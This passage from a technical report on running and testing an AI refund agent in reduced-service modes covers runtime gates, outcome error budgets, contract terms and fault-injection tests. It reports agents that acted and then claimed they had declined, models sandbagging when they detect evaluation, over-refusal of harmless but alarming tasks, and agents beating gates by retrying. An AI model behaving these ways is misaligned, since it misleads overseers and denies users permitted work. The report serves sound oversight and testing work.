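Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they have planned for. The shop's simple program would therefore need its own access to the payment system and could not depend on the model's API. Mehmood et al. (2021) relax the requirement to verify the simple controller in advance. In their Black-Box Simplex, the simple controller proposes a sequence of commands, and the decision module checks that sequence at runtime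 and stores it for use if needed.

*GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to AI agents in engineering and operations, using a rules engine to choose between learned agents and validated tools. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) warns that Simplex does not transfer easily to language models, because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware or plain logic errors. Simplex works best when a short check can recognise danger, so it is better suited to enforcing a payment limit than a rule against misleading customers.

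#### Checking a set of actions instead of each proposal

Language models can also defeat a check by making many attempts. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) considers a gate that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If an agent keeps proposing unsafe actions and the gate's errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong approval in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The agent need not be malicious, because agents normally retry after a rejection.

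Wan and colleagues have the gate work out the whole set of safe actions before it sees any proposal. For each order, the shop's software could list the permitted payments, such as "$50 to the original card, once". Repeated attempts then don't improve the agent's chance of getting a bad payment approved. They prove that the risk of an unsafe action depends on how often this set contains a mistake, whatever model makes the proposals. The shop can therefore change models without repeating its safety argument, although a worse model will complete fewer tasks.

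They also prove a limit on how well any gate can separate honest claims from fraudulent ones. If the two look exactly alike, a gate that pays 90% of the honest claims will also pay 90% of the fraudulent ones. If the gate's information differs between the two cases by an amount δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gate will still pay at least 90% − δ of the frauds, which is 40% at δ = 0.5. A contract can't get around this limit by requiring the gate to make few mistakes on both honest and fraudulent claims. The shop would have to collect better evidence, such as a scan of the returned parcel.

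### Five outcomes instead of one uptime figure

An uptime percentage can't show whether customers got what they needed in any of these modes. The shop would learn more by putting each request into one of five groups:

- *Correct completion*: the customer got the right refund on time.
- *Justified stop*: the agent was right not to carry on.
- *False stop*: the agent should have carried on.
- *Harmful completion*: the agent paid a fraudster, paid twice or did other damage.
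- *Technical fault*: a server error, crash or similar failure prevented an answer.

An escalated request stays unclassified until staff decide it or its deadline passes. A valid refund request then counts as a correct completion if staff paid it in time, or as a false stop if nobody answered.

Suppose an agent receives 300,000 requests in a month, of which 294,000 are valid and it should stop the other 6,000. The table shows an objective for each outcome, its error budget, and an invented result for the month.

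| Outcome | Objective | Error budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct completion | At least 99% of valid requests | 2,940 not completed | 4,655 not completed |
| Justified stop | At least 99% include a reason and a next step | 60 without | 40 without |
| False stop | At most 0.8% of valid requests | 2,352 | 4,410 |
| Harmful completion | At most 1 in 10,000 requests | 30 | 25 |
| Technical fault | At most 0.1% of requests | 300 | 245 |

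With 245 technical faults, the service's uptime by requests is 99.92%, which meets a 99.9% promise. But it completes only 98.4% of valid refunds and misses its 99% objective by 1,715 customers. False stops cause almost all of the shortfall. They cost the shop $22,050 in staff time, at $5 each, while the harmful completions cost $2,500, at $100 each.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, also extend error budgets from uptime to the quality of an agent's decisions. They calculate the budget as

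B = (1 − SLO) × N,

where N is the number of decisions, and count invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns against it along with ordinary failures. As the budget runs down, the agent loses autonomy and people review more of its work.

This is a good way to trigger a lower mode, but a single budget would work badly for the refund agent because it would treat 100 false stops and 100 payments to fraudsters as equally serious. And if false stops used up the budget, the lower mode would send more cases to overloaded staff, delaying even more valid refunds. In the four-mode design, therefore, only harmful completions lower the agent's mode. If there are too many false stops, the shop should adjust the filter or add reviewers.

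### Who decides whether a stop was justified

To count these outcomes, someone has to judge the stops. The example month had 10,385 stops, and reviewing each for 10 minutes would take about 1,730 hours, more than the five reviewers work in a month. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take 67 hours and give an estimate of about 4,400 false stops, give or take 500, which is precise enough to show that the service exceeded its budget of 2,352.

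Random sampling won't find harmful completions, because only about 1 payment in 12,000 is harmful. The shop has to rely on complaints, bank disputes and comparisons of payments with orders. Some complaints and disputes take weeks to arrive, so the month's count should stay open for perhaps 60 days.

#### Judging by the outcome or by the evidence

A stop can be reasonable and still turn out to be unnecessary. The shop does best by stopping any request with more than a 1 in 21 chance of fraud. If it stops ten claims that each have a 10% chance of fraud, about nine of the customers will be honest. Those nine are false stops in hindsight, but the evidence at the time justified all ten.

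The shop needs the first count to know how much its safeguards reduce service. The second is fairer for a contract because it doesn't penalise the supplier for a decision the shop would have made itself. The evidence should include anything the agent could easily have looked up. Otherwise, the supplier could excuse a careless stop by saying the agent hadn't read the order.

#### How each side could game the label

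A supplier that judges its own stops has an interest in calling them justified. It can write a policy so broad that almost any stop complies, or record false stops as technical faults when the budget for faults isn't used up. It might even train the agent to give vague answers and count them as completions.

The shop has the opposite interest. It could withhold information that would have cleared a claim, or send borderline requests to collect credits. After a stop, it could change its account of what its policy allowed.

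A model could judge the cases at lower cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to find errors in records of agents' work and rate the severity of each error from 0 to 10. But a judge built on the same model as the agent may repeat the agent's mistake, and one of the two parties still has to choose the judge.

A fairer arrangement is for both sides to label the same random sample without seeing each other's answers, and to send disagreements to an outside reviewer. They could include cases with known answers to check the reviewers. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) offers a machine-readable contract language for recording some of this. It lets the parties name who supplies each measurement and state how uncertain the measurement is.

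AgentSLA can also measure *drift*, the change in an average from one period to the next. If the false-stop rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5% in a week, the drift is one percentage point, which would trigger an alarm set at half a point. A rise of 0.1 points a week would never trigger that alarm, but the rate would still reach 1.5% after ten weeks, so the contract also needs a fixed limit on the rate itself.

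### Three published designs

AWS, the Agent Operating System and an autonomous solar telescope each have a published design for reduced service. The designs differ most in how specific they are about switching.

| Design | What triggers a change | How quickly | Return to normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS guidance | For example, 50% errors, or five timeouts in a row | Errors counted over 60 seconds | Tries the failed service again every 30 seconds |
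| Agent Operating System | A policy that weighs confidence, risk and whether the action is reversible | Depends on the implementation | With safeguards against rapid switching |
| Solar telescope | Three failed calls in a row | Under 60 seconds | After one successful call |

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends that developers design a series of fallbacks for each ability, such as another tool, then reduced service, then a person. Developers should also tell users when quality drops and set a target recovery time for each kind of failure. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, also from AWS, adds that each failure scenario needs written criteria for which fallback should start, how much ability the agent may lose and how long recovery should take. These recommendations cover much of a mode table, but developers still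 have to define the modes. AWS's example triggers would also miss a day of refusals that are returned as successful responses.

Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a draft general architecture for agents in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. An agent might use fixed local rules when remote models are unavailable, lose some abilities during an incident, or send its work to people when confidence drops. The system has to record the reduced mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal service. Tasks end as completed, terminated (deliberately stopped under a policy or by someone with authority) or failed. "Terminated" would cover both justified and false stops, so the shop would still have to separate them. Sharma and Shah suggest measuring unnecessary escalations and unsafe decisions to proceed, which would help.

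The most concrete design is for a solar telescope in China. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe four levels:

1. Agents using a remote language model analyse the sky and choose observations.
2. If the network fails, the agents send plain data summaries within 100 milliseconds, and a local model is meant to make the decisions.
3. If the local model fails too, the telescope's original rule-based system takes over.
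4. As a last resort, people operate the telescope.

A monitor times out each call to the remote model after five seconds. After three failures in a row, the system moves to the second level within a minute. The local model still needs dedicated hardware and performance tests, so the second level is only partly in place.

Tong and colleagues' design resembles Simplex because the original system had already run for two and a half years. Separate software and hardware also check every command, so the same limits apply at every level that uses a model. The weak point is that the telescope returns to normal after a single success, so it will keep switching back and forth if the connection keeps failing and recovering. This may do little harm to a telescope, but without the 30-minute wait in its mode table, the refund agent would keep changing what it promised customers.

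### Contract terms

Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a supplier. Current agreements mostly promise replies without server errors. An agreement based on modes and outcomes might contain these terms:

1. **Modes.** The supplier runs the agent only in the four listed modes and tells the shop within one minute when the mode changes.
2. **Safety.** The safety rules apply in every mode and during every change of mode.
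3. **Response.** Deadlines run from the arrival of the request. If the mode changes, the longest deadline applies.
4. **Full service.** At least 99% of each month's requests arrive in full mode, not counting periods when the shop itself ordered a lower one.
5. **Outcomes.** The supplier meets each of the five objectives separately and can't offset one against another.
6. **Judging.** Both sides label 400 random stops a month, using the evidence available at the time. An outside reviewer settles disagreements.
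7. **Changes.** The supplier gives 14 days' notice of a new model or safeguard setting, except in an emergency, and reports the false-stop rate before and after.
8. **Credits.** Beyond the monthly budgets, the supplier credits $5 for each false stop and $100 for each harmful completion.
9. **Safety stops.** Either side may halt the agent at once, without penalty, if it records a reason. The promises of the halted mode still apply.

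The supplier would probably add conditions, which AgentSLA also allows. For example, the objectives might apply only while the shop sends fewer than 15,000 requests a day.

#### Objections from suppliers

A contract that paid credits only for false stops would reward the supplier for weakening its safeguards. With credits of $5 for a false stop and $100 for a missed harm, a supplier that has used up both budgets does best to stop a request when the chance of harm is above 1 in 21, which is the threshold the shop would choose. These credits don't set the right threshold when the harm would fall on people outside the contract. No credit to a shop could match the harm of helping someone make a biological weapon, so the parties should exclude stops in such areas from the credits and only report how many there were.

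Setting the size of the credits is harder. In the example month, false stops exceeded their budget by 2,058, for a credit of $10,290. If the supplier charges 5 cents a request, it earns $15,000 that month, and it would surely demand a cap. A cap of 25% of that revenue would be $3,750, which the supplier would reach after 750 excess false stops. Further mistakes would then cost it nothing. Giving the shop the right to leave after two bad months would preserve some of the supplier's incentive to avoid them.

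The supplier also depends on a model company that probably won't offer it the same terms. If that company suddenly tightens a classifier, the supplier owes the shop credits for a change it didn't make, so it will charge the shop for taking that risk.

#### Objections from buyers

A budget of 30 harmful completions limits how many payments to fraudsters are acceptable, though some buyers will dislike it because it looks like permission to make them. Without a budget, such payments can still happen, and the parties will not have agreed how many are too many. For harms that no number of good refunds could justify, such as publishing the customer list, the parties can set the budget at zero and make any breach a reason to halt the agent.

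Buyers may also worry that the supplier will use the lower modes to avoid meeting its normal promises. The limit on time outside full mode helps, but it allows about seven hours a month, and the supplier could use all of them on the busiest day of the year. A shop with a holiday rush could ask for a separate limit during those weeks.

The most practical objection is the cost of reviewing stops. At $5 a review, labelling 400 stops costs each side $2,000 a month. That may be worthwhile for a shop that pays $15,000 for the service. A shop a tenth of the size would pay $1,500 for the service and need nearly as large a sample for the same precision. Small shops could share one sample through the supplier, but if the classifier worked well for most of them and blocked every customer of a shop that sells rat poison, the average might hide the problem.

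## How to test that an agent degrades as specified

A supplier can sign a contract with four modes and five outcome targets without knowing whether its agent will meet them. Many of the terms concern unusual events, such as a broken fraud filter or a disguised fraud, so weeks of normal service reveal little about whether the agent meets those terms. The shop and its supplier have to create the events on purpose to test it.

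### Matched tests

A *matched test* has two nearly identical versions of each task, one that the agent should complete and one where it should stop. The "safe twins" in *BLINDSPOT* work similarly.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, use four versions of each task, so that they can vary how alarming a request sounds separately from whether it is permissible. One set of four concerns a $50,000 invoice:

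| Version | What the user asks for | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly harmless | Add a mock invoice to a budget log in a test environment | Complete it |
| Harmless but alarming | "Inject a fabricated invoice" into the log, in an isolated test environment | Complete it |
| Harmful but routine | Before an audit, enter the invoice with an "adjusted amount" and upload the log to the real financial system | Stop |
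| Openly harmful | Add a falsified invoice to mislead the auditors | Stop |

A language model writes these versions from a harmful task. It makes the task safe with the smallest change it can, then adds alarming words without changing what the agent has to do. It writes the routine-sounding version by presenting the harmful task as office work while keeping the harmful steps. An automated verifier sends faulty sets back for revision. People checked 2,787 sets, and 98% of their judgments confirmed the intended contrast between the two misleading versions.

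The benchmark uses 1,000 sets, for a total of 4,000 tasks. The agent works with simulated tools and does not know which version of a task it has. Two automated judges read the full record of its actions and the final state of the environment. One scores helpfulness and the other scores the safety of the tool calls. Both use a scale from 0 to 3, on which a score of 2 is a pass. An agent that uploads the false invoice should therefore fail on safety, whatever it tells the user.

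Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of models and agent software. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Completed harmless but alarming tasks | Acted safely on harmful but routine tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
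| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

Kimi K3 completed twice as many of the alarming tasks as GPT-5.5 and got the same safety score, so GPT-5.5's extra caution seems mostly not to have improved its safety here. The two versions of Qwen3.8-27B look more like one model with two refusal thresholds. SmolLM3 is very small and probably couldn't do most of the tasks.

The low completion rates would not carry over to a refund desk, because few customers write the way these test requests are written. One harmless request tells the agent to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system and "zero in on" a student, when the user only wants to publish praise for her. It is understandable for an agent to hesitate at that wording.

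The scores are also less precise than they look. Human and automated helpfulness scores were within one point of each other 91% of the time, but one point can be the difference between a pass and a fail. Two people scoring the same run agreed exactly on helpfulness only about half the time. The benchmark also leaves out runs with no valid score, whereas the shop would have to count a crashed run as a technical fault.

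Yang and colleagues then trained a small model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action. It raised GPT-5.5's completion of the alarming tasks to 57.8% and left its safety on the routine-sounding ones at 99.5%. But GPT-5.5's safety score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so a developer who looked only at the two misleading versions would have missed the drop.

To test the refund agent, the shop can write pairs of cases that fall on either side of each mode's limits. In small-refunds mode, the agent should pay a valid $19 refund but only draft a $21 one. In full mode, it should refund a broken lamp if the order contains one lamp, but ask if the order contains two at different prices.

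### Agents that act and then say they stopped

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 matched pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools. If a task involves changing something, a program checks the log for the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message declines the task or asks for clarification.

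Each pair has one version of a task that the agent should complete and one where it should stop, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Multiplying these rates gives 47.6%, close to the 45.7% of pairs they actually got right on average, so being good at a task hardly helped a model recognise when not to do it.

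When the agents should have stopped, they behaved in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last group is small but could corrupt the shop's figures. If the refund agent paid a fraudster but reported that it had declined the refund, a shop relying on the agent's messages would record a harmful completion as a justified stop. The shop should classify outcomes from the payment records instead.

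In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. People checked a sample and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. Although the models had instructions to check feasibility first, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Continuing until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as stopping early. When one model planned the work and another carried it out, the best pair wrongly continued in 2.6% of cases.

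Agents sometimes gave the right answer without the missing tool. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 such cases, and in 91 the agent wrote the answer without calling the tools it needed, possibly because the public test was in its training data. The shop should therefore write new test cases and keep them private.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

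Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a program between agents and their tools that could cause six faults:

- a few wrong characters in a tool's output
- wrong words or values in the output
- output of the wrong type, such as a number in place of text
- an error message
- a 30-second delay
- no reply at all

To make the mix of faults realistic, they classified 57,240 discussions from public software projects that provide tools for agents. Of the failures they could fully classify, about 71% were error messages and 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call. The program picked faults in these proportions, but each permanent fault affected every later call, so nearly all the faults that occurred were permanent. They ran 25 tasks with two models and three agent frameworks, three times each, which gave 450 runs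 with fault injection on and 900 without faults.

The average task score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet the agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, so a monitor that counted only finished tasks would have missed most of the damage. The researchers sorted the 450 runs into six groups:

| Outcome | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaffected | Described upcoming conferences from memory after a tool failed | 7–19%, depending on the setup |
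| Partial degradation | Mixed some real data on fruit with remembered figures | 56% |
| Tool bypass | Converted units from memory without calling the tool | 6% |
| Non-completion | Kept retrying until it ran out of turns | 7% |
| Graceful degradation | Said the map search was down and offered another approach | 12–24% for these two together |
| Catastrophic completion | Apologised that it could not use the tools and gave no answer | |

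The combined range in the table is what remains after subtracting the other groups, so agents degraded gracefully in less than a quarter of runs.

The scoring also rewards some behaviour that would be dangerous in a refund agent. The agent that described conferences from memory scored 9.4, while the one that reported a broken map search scored zero. If the order database fails, the refund agent should report the failure and must not issue a refund based on a guess about what the customer bought. The shop therefore needs its own pass marks for how the agent handles such failures.

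When tools failed, gpt-oss-120B and the smaller gpt-oss-20B kept about the same share of their normal scores. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit from size, and both models belong to one family. The agent framework may matter more, but that evidence is also weak.

In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the agents never worked out that a fault was permanent. They kept changing small details and retrying, much like the coding agents that carried on after they had enough evidence to stop. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent, so we can learn little from the study about brief outages, where retrying is the right response.

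#### Faults in the model's own replies

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can inject faults into calls to the model and to tools, such as by delaying a model's reply. The refund shop should also inject refusals that arrive with a success code, because its error monitoring would not detect them.

#### When the agent sees the evidence

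The same fault can test different things in different runs. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline tool that reports a successful booking change when nothing has changed. One agent rereads the booking before it tells the customer the result, and another rereads it only afterwards. If both say the change went through, only the first has ignored evidence it already had.

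He and colleagues ran 1,191 tests with such faults. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In only 17 of those runs did the evidence appear before the agent first used the information. So if the refund shop injects a false payment confirmation, it should record when the agent checked the payment and when the agent emailed the customer.

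### What to measure in a drill

A drill tests the whole service, including the staff and the software around the agent. Six measurements cover most of what can go wrong when the shop halts the refund agent:

| Measurement | How to take it | Possible pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to the safe state | Time from the order until no payment is half finished | No new payments after 5 seconds, handover within 5 minutes |
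| Mode entered | Compare the log with the mode table | Halted, whatever mode the agent was in |
| Side effects after the stop | Check the payment company's records and the sent emails | None, except from steps already under way |
| Work lost | Count the finished steps that someone has to repeat | None |
| Time to recovery | Time from the repair until the backlog is gone | Every waiting customer gets an answer by the promised deadline |
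| Human reached | Call the person on duty without warning | Someone with authority opens the handover note within 10 minutes |

Recovery takes longer than restarting the agent. A one-hour halt leaves about 400 requests waiting, and an agent working at 1.5 times its usual rate needs two more hours to clear them. The shop should also check for side effects again the next day, because a payment request that was in transit during the drill may take effect later.

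The refund agent can move down between its four modes in six ways and return to full service in three. The shop should test all nine transitions, and sometimes trigger two faults at once to check that the agent enters the lower of the two modes specified for those faults. It should also monitor what the agent does during each transition. If the fraud filter fails and the agent takes 40 seconds to enter draft mode, the agent meets its one-minute limit, but any payment it makes without a fraud check during those 40 seconds breaks a safety rule.

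### Rehearsing a shutdown on live traffic

A test copy of the service may differ from the real one. It may have an old password, for instance, or lack the phone number of the person on duty. Engineers therefore also inject controlled faults into live systems, a practice called *chaos engineering*. They limit the damage by starting with a small share of traffic. For the refund agent, a rehearsal could go like this:

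1. Run the drill on a test copy with fake payments until it passes.
2. Write down the expected result and the conditions for ending the live drill early, such as a single duplicate payment.
3. Send a random 1% of requests to a separate copy of the agent, and leave the other 99% alone.
4. Halt that copy while extra staff are on duty.
5. Match its payments to its orders, and compare its customers' waiting times with everyone else's.
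6. Repeat with 5% and then 20% of requests, and later at night.

A one-day drill on 1% of traffic affects about 100 customers, which is a small part of the roughly 3,000 requests a month that the contract allows outside full mode. The shop should use faults that only delay these customers. To test a wrong payment or fraud, it can place its own orders and pay into its own account.

A small drill can't show whether the staff could handle a full shutdown. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts before they failed in a larger one in San Francisco. The shop can run a more realistic test by sending a fifth of its traffic to one of its five reviewers, which gives that reviewer the same workload as a full shutdown would.

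### How many runs a test needs

If the true false-stop rate is p, the probability of seeing no false stops in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough clean runs to make this probability 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a rate of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes typical tests that run an agent 10 to 50 times on a task. Fifty clean runs are compatible with a false-stop rate of up to 5.8%.

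Each false stop that the tester observes raises the number of runs needed:

| False stops observed | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | About 4,740 |
| 3 | About 7,750 |
| 12 | About 19,400 |

A supplier should expect some false stops during testing, even if its agent is good. An agent with a true false-stop rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without one. If the test instead uses 19,400 runs and allows up to 12 false stops, the agent has about an 82% chance of passing. Both sides should also fix the number of runs in advance. An agent exactly at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-run test, but if the supplier can try ten times and report the best result, the chance rises to 40%.

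The runs have to be different enough to count separately. If the shop runs 30 orders 100 times each, and the agent always treats the same order the same way, the shop has tested only 30 cases. A clean result then shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found a similar problem in AI developers' published zero and near-zero results. One of OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that each allowed 30 attempts, so neither count can be treated as a number of independent trials.

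#### Rare missed stops

Showing that an agent misses fewer than one dangerous request in a million takes about 3 million dangerous test requests with no misses. At a cent a run, that costs $30,000, but writing 3 million different attacks and judging the results would be much harder. Live traffic contains too few dangerous requests to help much. If 1 request in 10,000 is fraudulent, the refund shop sees about one fraudulent request a day, so it would need ten months to show that the agent misses fewer than 1% of them.

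Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should change a tester's beliefs. If the tester wants to know whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 prompts with no harmful answers reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. If the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, the same result reduces the odds of the higher rate by 93%. Clean tests are therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

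Testing with skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than running more prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the attack fails once, that provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. For the refund shop, a week with an experienced fraud investigator may provide more evidence than another million automated tests. But the investigator would have to know which attacks work mainly on unsafe systems, and possibly nobody has measured that.

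### Why test rates may not carry over

Matched tests contain a much higher share of difficult cases than live traffic does. Suppose the refund agent wrongly stops 5% of difficult valid requests and 0.05% of easy ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its false-stop rate is about 2.5%. If only 1% of live requests are difficult, the live rate is about 0.1%.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of reweighting, in which testers multiply the failure rate for each class of case by how often that class occurs in real use. The result depends on the traffic, so if a new product raises the share of difficult requests to 3%, the live failure rate doubles to 0.2% even though the agent hasn't changed. Reweighting also can't correct for cases that nobody thought to test.

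Models can also deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation, as Kaur points out. Attackers change their methods when one stops working, so a success rate against last month's attacks may not apply to this month's.

Bouke shows why a rate measured with one limit on attempts does not apply to another. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of ending in an action outside the agent's permissions and a 1% chance of finishing the task properly. An agent that gets 10 attempts oversteps in 9% of tasks, while one that gets 50 oversteps in 32%. A supplier that tests with 10 attempts and deploys with 50 would badly underestimate the risk.

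### Retesting after a provider changes something

According to Pan and colleagues, evidence about an AI system may no longer be valid after its model, prompt, policy or tools change, so the operator should record the change and retest the affected parts. Claude Fable customers who followed this advice would have done both often in 2026, because Anthropic changed a classifier or released a new version of the model four times between July and November.

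A program that blocks refunds over $20 works the same way with any model, so it doesn't need a new test, but the false-stop rate, the escalation threshold and the response to broken tools may all change. With 14 days' notice, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 cases for about $60 and look closely at the cases where they differ. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents, helps avoid lucky passes by requiring the whole confidence interval for the success rate to lie above the passing threshold.

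Some changes come without notice, so the shop should also send a fixed set of valid requests every day. Suppose it sends 300, and the normal false-stop rate is 0.1%. An alarm that sounds when three or more are stopped would go off by mistake about once in 280 days. If a new classifier raised the rate to 2%, the alarm would have a 94% chance of detecting it on the first day. At a cent each, these requests cost $3 a day.

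### What a contract or a regulator can rely on

Test results are strongest for the parts of the service that ordinary software controls. A drill can show that a halt order stops new payments within five seconds, and an engineer can inspect the code to see why. This helps a regulator check whether a person can bring the system to a safe state, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires. A drill can also show that a bank's loan decisions continue when its lending agent is off.

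A contract can also include a false-stop rate, as long as it specifies the mix of requests, the number of different cases, the limit on attempts and the exact version of the agent. The pre-launch test mainly helps the buyer judge whether the service is good enough to start. After launch, the monthly sample of real stops is better evidence because it comes from the shop's own customers.

No practical number of clean runs can rule out rare catastrophic failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for AI agents with dangerous abilities, warns against treating these certificates as unconditional safety claims because they depend on assumptions that audits do not test. A regulator should therefore ask what limits the damage when the agent fails to stop. For the refund agent, that limit could be a cap on unreviewed payments, which the shop can test in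 an afternoon.
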